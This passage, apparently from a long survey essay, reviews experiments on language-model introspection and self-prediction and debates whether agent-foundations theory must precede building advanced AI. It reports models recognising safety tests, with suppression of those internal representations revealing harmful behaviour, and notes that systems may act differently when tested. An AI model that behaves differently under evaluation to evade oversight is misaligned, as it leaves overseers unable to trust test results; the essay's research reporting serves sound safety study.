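Song and colleagues' own test controls for resemblance between models. They measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, then asked it which is better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, they should predict its answers better than the probabilities of a very similar model do, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Across 21 open models, the researchers found no such advantage for grammar or for predicting words. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities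 never exceeded 0.25.

The two results are compatible. Song and colleagues did not train their models in self-prediction, and before such training, Binder's models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

Work from 2026 is also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder's comparison with two smaller models, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. In both cases, the other model predicted these effects as well as the model itself did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was a better guide to its behaviour than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. However, the other model always came from a different family, so resemblance could account for this too. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reported privileged access in frontier models, but the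 ability didn't transfer easily between tasks.

A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model does only because the other model is less similar to it. To rule this out, someone could train a nearly identical model on the first model's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Llama's, and see whether the first model still predicts itself better.

### Describing one's own dispositions

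In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a particular habit, then asked the models to describe it. Lederman and Mahowald report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models trained to take risks could describe this tendency when asked. Models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The models' original training text may already link insecure code with statements about writing it, so training on the code would also make those statements more likely.

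A habit with no such links in the text is a better test. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying things, and the models reported those weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input. The models may have stored the knowledge during training instead of observing themselves as they answered, but stored knowledge is enough for a self-model if the system uses it.

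Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about habits that models already have. They studied 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects, separately for each exam subject. The models then had to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real rates, and 0 means that they are no guide at all:

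| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given a record of its behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
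| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information made the predictions more accurate, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Similarity between models doesn't explain this, because on some evaluations most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Frontier models were not significantly more accurate about themselves than smaller ones. Asking about "you" did consistently lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

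Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". That seems a fair description of these answers. Similarly, a laptop that dims its screen after three hours because most laptops are running low by then has no estimate of its own charge. The result is less clear for long tasks with tools, because the models were given only the opening situation, and the rest may have been hard to predict.

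Testing a model doesn't always work better than asking it. When Blandfort and Pawar ran the models on new scenarios generated from the same descriptions, the results correlated at only 0.14 with the models' behaviour on the real evaluations. The upgrade planner's sample tasks could similarly mislead it if they aren't close enough to its actual work.

### Detecting one's own internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network passes on long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed these numbers in several of Anthropic's Claude models:

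1. He recorded the activations when he asked a model to talk about some word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector that stands for dust.
2. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, he added the vector to the activations while the model answered.

A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before writing the concept's name, and then named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, its answer must have depended on the activations. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean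 remains calm and undisturbed."

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of the reports of an injection may also be a side effect of the injection itself. Under one strong injection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

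Detection also depends on the prompt and the concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model detected only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection might simply make the model more likely to say the concept's name. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model tested reported 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time.

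Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials, they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen, which had both passed a test like Lindsey's, often chose "injection" in these trials when the only other choice was "nothing". When "the prompt" was added as a third choice, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "nothing". The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual.

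Singh and colleagues also doubt that better scores would settle the matter. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could be very accurate. They want evidence of reflection in the programming-language sense, as in 3-LISP. If the system used the threshold rule's output, the rule could still provide a self-model, like the battery estimate, but it would not be reflection.

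An injection can also be easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. The model therefore learned to report a signal that a simple classifier could already detect, which is much easier than explaining its own reasoning.

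*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which internal states a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they swapped this for the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the paper for general readers.

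That result is unsurprising, because they had picked these directions for their effect on words. In a more informative test, they split ordinary concept vectors, like Lindsey's, into a part made from these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong swap of the remainder did so in 5%. So the model's reports seem to depend on a small part of its internal state.

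However, a model could use a representation of soccer to name the sport without representing the fact that it is thinking about soccer. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the active words included "thoughts" and "focused" as well as "orange", but these may only reflect the instruction. A better sign that a model represents its own thinking is that "damn" became active when a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid. Causing such a failure without mentioning thoughts in the prompt could show more clearly whether the active words reflect the model's representation of its own thinking or only the instruction.

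### Knowing one's situation

Situational awareness includes knowing what kind of system one is, who made it and how people are using it. A model can learn much of this from text. As Binder and colleagues note, a model that says it is GPT-4o probably got this fact from its training or its prompt. In their experiments, training models to predict their own behavior improved performance on one task in a test of situational awareness, a task similar to those used in training, but gave no consistent improvement on the others. The training also didn't clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

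There is better evidence that models represent when someone is testing them. During safety tests, Anthropic's researchers sometimes found that the directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active, and removing them could reveal harmful behaviour. The model was therefore using this information to choose what to do, as a self-model requires. These results concern tests rather than training, but they support the earlier objection to Fields and colleagues that a network can infer its situation from its input.

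When a model detects that it is being tested, it is probably just recognising text that looks like a test. Introspection couldn't reveal the test, because two copies of a model with the same weights and the same input do the same calculations, apart from any random choices, even if only one of them is being tested. For this ability, it makes more sense to ask whether the model's beliefs about its situation are correct and affect what it does than to look for privileged access to its own internal states.

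### How do measured self-models compare with the theories?

The formal theories assume much better self-knowledge than anyone has measured:

| Theory | Self-knowledge it assumes or provides | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene's recursion theorem | A program can use an exact description of its own code | Models predicted themselves without reading their own weights |
| Logical induction | Beliefs about one's own beliefs become accurate in the long run | After training, Llama was right about simple features of its short answers 48.5% of the time |
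| *Tiling Without Omniscience* | Errors about one's later choices shrink to zero with learning | Frontier models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones |
| Wyeth's modified AIXI | An agent can compare what it did with what it would have done | Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes disowned a word that someone had put in its answer |

The third comparison is loose, because a larger model isn't the same as one model that has learned for longer. The last comparison comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The language model seems to use a trace of what it was about to say, which takes less work than recalculating it as Wyeth's agent does. But Lindsey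 could make the model's answer wrong by altering the trace.

None of these experiments confirms or refutes a theorem about self-reference. Most of them also avoid the situation that makes self-prediction paradoxical, in which a system sees a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. Binder and colleagues, for example, asked for the prediction in one conversation and measured the behaviour in another, so the model couldn't see its prediction when it acted.

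Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could improve the models' predictions of the recorded behaviour, but it also unintentionally changed how they behaved, so a tuned model partly described the model it had been before fine-tuning. This is the closest link to the theory, since MacKay's scientist had the same problem.

One could turn this into an experiment by measuring the new behaviour, training the model on the new record, and repeating. If each round changed the behaviour half as much as the last, the record and the behaviour would approach a fixed point, just as forecasts of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 cups of coffee approach 2. If the changes didn't shrink, the record would never match the behaviour.

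A second experiment could use the sentence "my price today is below 0.6" by asking a model how likely it is that the percentage it is about to give will be below 60. Researchers would see whether its answers approach 60% with practice, as a logical inductor's prices do. A model that always answered 90% would be wrong about itself, but it wouldn't refute the theorem, which covers only logical inductors.

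## Must the theory come before the systems?

If a language model is wrong about its own answers, engineers can measure the errors and retrain it without a theorem about logical inductors. The practical case for theory is that this method will stop being good enough as AI systems become more capable. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made that case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research plan for MIRI. They accepted that inventions often come before the theory that explains them, but claimed that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

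### What testing leaves open

One of their examples is an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this design in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A more capable system could find many more such shortcuts, including some that people can't test for because they haven't imagined them.

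Demski and Garrabrant give a mathematical version of the worry. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. We can't understand its code, so we watch what it prints. Some programs of length L eventually print a 0. Let BB(L) be the most steps any of them takes to do so, which is a form of the Busy Beaver function. To be certain that an arbitrary program of length L is safe, we would have to watch it for BB(L) steps.

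BB(L) grows faster than any computable function. If some computable function always stayed above it, a program could use that function to calculate how long to watch each program and so determine, for every program, whether it ever prints a 0. No program can do this. Averaging over the roughly 2^L programs of length L doesn't help much, because BB(L) divided by 2^L still outgrows every computable function.

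This result covers all programs and all future time, but engineers need much less. The upgrade planner's owners might be satisfied if a new version worked for a year. Even then, testing supports only modest conclusions. Suppose the new version has passed all 1,000 sample tasks, and that before testing we considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that it passes the next 1,000 is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. The calculation also assumes that the later tasks resemble the samples and that the new version doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

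Besides tests, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but they thought work on the statement could start immediately.

### Chess trees and cannonballs

Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model for such a statement. They wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow necessarily from the position in the way that each step in algebra follows from the last. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw a tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the ends of the games. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical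 program should approximate.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2018, in a dialogue set in a world where people have learned to fly by trial and error but have no calculus or Newtonian physics. One character wants to send a rocket to the Moon, while the other wants to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The second argues that someone who can't solve this simpler problem isn't ready to aim a rocket. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay with the same analogy, separates this theoretical work from two other tasks, reaching escape velocity safely and choosing where to land.

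MIRI calls such research "deconfusion", and infinity is a standard example. One can argue that there are twice as many whole numbers as even numbers, since half of the whole numbers are odd, or that there are equally many, since doubling pairs each whole number with an even one. Georg Cantor ended the confusion by defining two sets as the same size when their members can be paired off. Proponents hope that the current confusion about "agent" and "choice" can be resolved in a similar way.

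The claim that such research is necessary can mean several things. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four arguments for it, which its supporters had not always kept apart:

| Argument | What the research has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights, for example into how a flawed decision procedure might fail |
| Deconfusion | Concepts clear enough for people to notice, explain and fix safety problems |
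| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI system from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do |

The first argument is easy to accept, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to any other. The other three are all arguments that nobody will be able to make smarter-than-human AI safe without this research.

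### Is there an exact theory to find?

The rocket analogy assumes that there is something like Newton's laws for agents. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in *Realism about rationality* (2018), asking whether rationality is more like momentum or reproductive fitness. Momentum has a short definition that applies to everything from cannonballs to planets. Fitness is a useful idea in biology, but what makes an organism fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings. If intelligence resembles fitness, we might learn little about any actual mind from a short theory of ideal reasoning.

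Demski replied that his work did not depend on there being one true theory of rationality. He was still confused about the things people use words like "agency" to describe, and he thought AI safety was close to hopeless while that confusion lasted. This deconfusion argument is a fair answer to Ngo. A biologist who understands natural selection makes fewer mistakes about fitness than one who doesn't, even without a formula that covers every organism. But clearer concepts alone would not guarantee that the planner's next version would keep its goal, which is what its owners hoped for.

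Demski has also said that he expects people eventually to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim use his distinction between building agents and predicting them to show how much the exact theories would have to achieve. A theory for building agents has to work for only one design, but it would help only if developers adopted that design. A theory for predicting agents has to work for every design, including networks whose reasoning nobody understands. It could be useful whatever developers built, but it would run into Rice's theorem if it promised exact answers about every program.

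Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a related concern about the number of inferences between a theory of rationality and a working system. A theory of ideal choice has to support a theory of limited agents, which has to support a design, which has to work once it is turned into code. If each of four such steps has an 80% chance of holding up, the chance that all four do is about 41%. Newton's laws, by contrast, are exact enough that long chains of calculation based on them remain accurate. Rice and Manheim note that an imprecise theory can still make useful predictions, but people can't build further theories on it.

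### Building first and explaining later

James Watt fitted a governor to a steam engine in 1788, and engineers relied on experience and adjustment for eighty years before James Clerk Maxwell published his mathematical theory of governors in 1868. Companies have likewise trained present AI systems without solving any of the open problems about embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant themselves point out that evolution produced the human brain by brute-force search, a process that required no understanding.

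An experimenter could therefore propose to continue in small steps. At each step, they would build a system slightly more capable than the last, contain it with security measures that only a far more capable system could defeat, and learn from what goes wrong. The first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded because engineers had practised on easier flights. This suggests that people can take a dangerous step without many failures if they can rehearse most of it safely.

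A defender of theory can answer that those engineers already had Newton's laws, so they could work out which lessons from a low orbit would still apply near the Moon. Nobody has an equivalent for AI systems, so what people learn from a slightly superhuman system may not apply to a much more capable one. Engineers could also try again after a faulty governor wrecked an engine, but the failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system might leave no chance for a second attempt. Evolution is an awkward precedent for the experimenters too, because it selected for reproduction, yet people want many other things and some now understand evolution well enough to manipulate it.

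Both sides depend on how large the steps in capability will be and whether people could recover from the first serious failure, and theorems about ideal agents can't settle either question. Experiment may be enough if the steps are small and the failures recoverable. Otherwise, the case for having a theory first is much stronger. Experiment would be needed in any case, because even a perfect definition of good reasoning wouldn't show that a particular machine meets it.

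### Ideal agents and trained networks

A different criticism is that these theories describe the wrong kind of machine. AIXI and Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle have unlimited computing power and choose actions by rules their designers specified, whereas a language model has limited computing power and learns its behavior in training. It isn't obvious why results about such agents should apply to language models.

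Demski and Garrabrant answer that our basic concepts of agency break down once the agent is part of its world, and that developers who rely on those concepts will be in a bad position. They say they never meant to connect each open problem to a particular failure. They don't expect a future system to be written in formal logic, or to cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals". They compare their work to science, which follows curiosity, rather than to engineering, which starts from what a system must do. In *Embedded Agency* they present it as an intellectual puzzle and leave others to debate whether it is needed in practice.

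This answer makes it hard to test whether the theory is necessary. If no particular failure would show that the theory was missing, developers could go without it for years and neither side would have to change its mind.

Wentworth's later position is more demanding. He thinks anyone who tries to apply his results about abstraction directly to language models is probably deeply confused about both. He plans to work out the core of a theory of agency, find out how to use it in practice, and only then turn to real systems. AI might speed up the research at some point, but he says this possibility doesn't change what he should do now.

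The hardest step, connecting the theory to real systems, then comes last. In chess the connection is clear, because a practical program searches part of Shannon's tree. Nobody has yet found a part of a language model that approximates a logical inductor, and current models show far less self-knowledge in tests than the theories assume. Until someone makes the connection, critics are right that the theorems give few specific predictions about trained networks.

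*My research agenda in agent foundations* includes two questions aimed at this gap. The first is how to examine a machine-learning system and determine whether it is, or contains, an agent. The second is whether a powerful optimiser could be limited by its nature to one domain, as a container limits stored energy. An answer to either could help a safety evaluator even if the system looked nothing like AIXI.

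### The research programme since 2024

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and began arguing for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. This shift is consistent with the original argument, because someone who thinks the theory is necessary and won't be ready has good reason to oppose building the systems. But people who doubted the programme from the start can reasonably see its slow progress as evidence for their view.

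The research has continued in smaller groups. Demski and new co-authors went on to study trust between successive agents, Kosoy is still developing infra-Bayesian learning theory, and Wyeth and Hutter are extending AIXI. *Our research agenda*, from a group called Dovetail, describes a bet that a system's safety can be worked out mathematically from general features of its architecture, without experiments on existing models. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, includes agent foundations and formal models of trust in its theory track.

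The best-funded newcomer is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded in September 2026. Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal that summer. Critch co-wrote *Logical Induction* and proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists and that its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

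### The wider call for a mathematics of AI

MAISI's aims are broader than a theory of self-reference. Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", but the problem he described was how to work out what a neural network has learned by looking at the numbers inside it. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, a November essay for *Time*, Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely and rigorously.

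The Oxford mathematician Grindrod made a similar call in February 2026, in *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation of AI*. His main complaints about present AI are its opaque workings and hidden biases. He wants to use probability, geometry and the theory of dynamical systems to explain why networks fail and to guarantee how well they perform. A proven limit on how far a small change to an image can alter a network's answer would be the kind of result he wants, but it wouldn't help Emmy with any of her problems. Grindrod never mentions self-reference, and he applies probability theory as it stands, while Demski and Garrabrant think it needs repair.

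Other projects also belong to this wider movement:

- RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, counts Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, among its founders. It wants researchers to define safety properties in advance and invent mechanisms that guarantee them.
- The Alignment Research Center has eight employees, who are looking for a mathematical way to know in advance what an AI system will do, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a report in *The New York Times*.
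- ARIA, a British government research funder, supports 15 projects with up to £500,000 each, as listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. Few of their titles suggest an interest in self-reference. One, for instance, is about verifying hardware.

RESI agrees with Soares and Fallenstein that testing can find failures but can't show that an important kind of failure is absent. Its main precedent is cryptography, where people invented, broke and patched ciphers until researchers defined what "secure" should mean and designed systems that met the definition under explicit assumptions. This shows that a vague safety concept can sometimes be made exact. RESI's second precedent is aviation, where people flew, crashed and made repairs until they could model turbulence well enough to design for it. That example supports the experimenters at least as well, because people built aircraft before they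 had that theory.

### When AI systems prove the theorems

AI systems now produce research mathematics, which could make a missing theory much quicker to develop. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and nine outside mathematicians verified it and wrote it up. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* also describes a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge announced and credited to Claude Fable 5. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) reports that a later version of Fable helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in mid-November.

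At least one such result concerns self-referential agents. AI agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' formal proofs about DupocBot and its relatives. In this case, as in the others, the AI systems worked on questions that someone could state exactly.

Some of the open problems about embedded agents are of this kind, such as whether DupocBot can find a short enough proof about CupodTrollBot and whether normalised joint AIXI can learn worlds that involve chance. Researchers could give either problem to an AI system today. But they can't ask it to prove the right theory of logical counterfactuals, because nobody has specified what would make a theory right. *Our research agenda* says that its problems lack well-defined criteria for success and that the task is to find the definitions. In February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer said that he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language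 model producing a genuinely new concept (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). The results above came later, but they aren't clearly examples of one, since proving or refuting an old conjecture need not involve a new concept.

Fast proofs can still help people choose definitions. RESI plans to use AI agents to stress-test definitions as well as to write and check proofs. A definition often looks good until someone works out what follows from it. For example, if a system's goal is defined as continuing to exist, a stone counts as an excellent regulator. An AI system could search for such consequences in hours and help researchers reject many bad definitions, though the researchers would still have to judge which consequences are absurd.

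Could an AI system make those judgements too? Soares and Fallenstein foresaw that machines might eventually do much of the research, and they chose problems that they thought people couldn't safely hand over. They suggested that it might be safe to ask a very capable system for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, because probability theory defines what the system should approximate. Before probability theory, people could only have asked for good ways to revise one's confidence, and they couldn't have checked whether the system had understood the request. The planner's owners likewise can't check whether a system has understood what they mean by "the same goal".

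The owners would also need to understand whatever definition the system gave them. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether people can learn concepts from a machine, as 72news.ru reports. She found ideas in the play of AlphaZero, a chess system, that were new to people, and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions where AlphaZero had used these ideas. The grandmasters got better at solving the problems, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas. Kim acknowledges that chess problems have no obvious counterpart in science. A grandmaster can also test a half-understood idea in a game, while the owners would have no comparable way to test a half-understood definition of their planner's goal before installing the version that relied on it.
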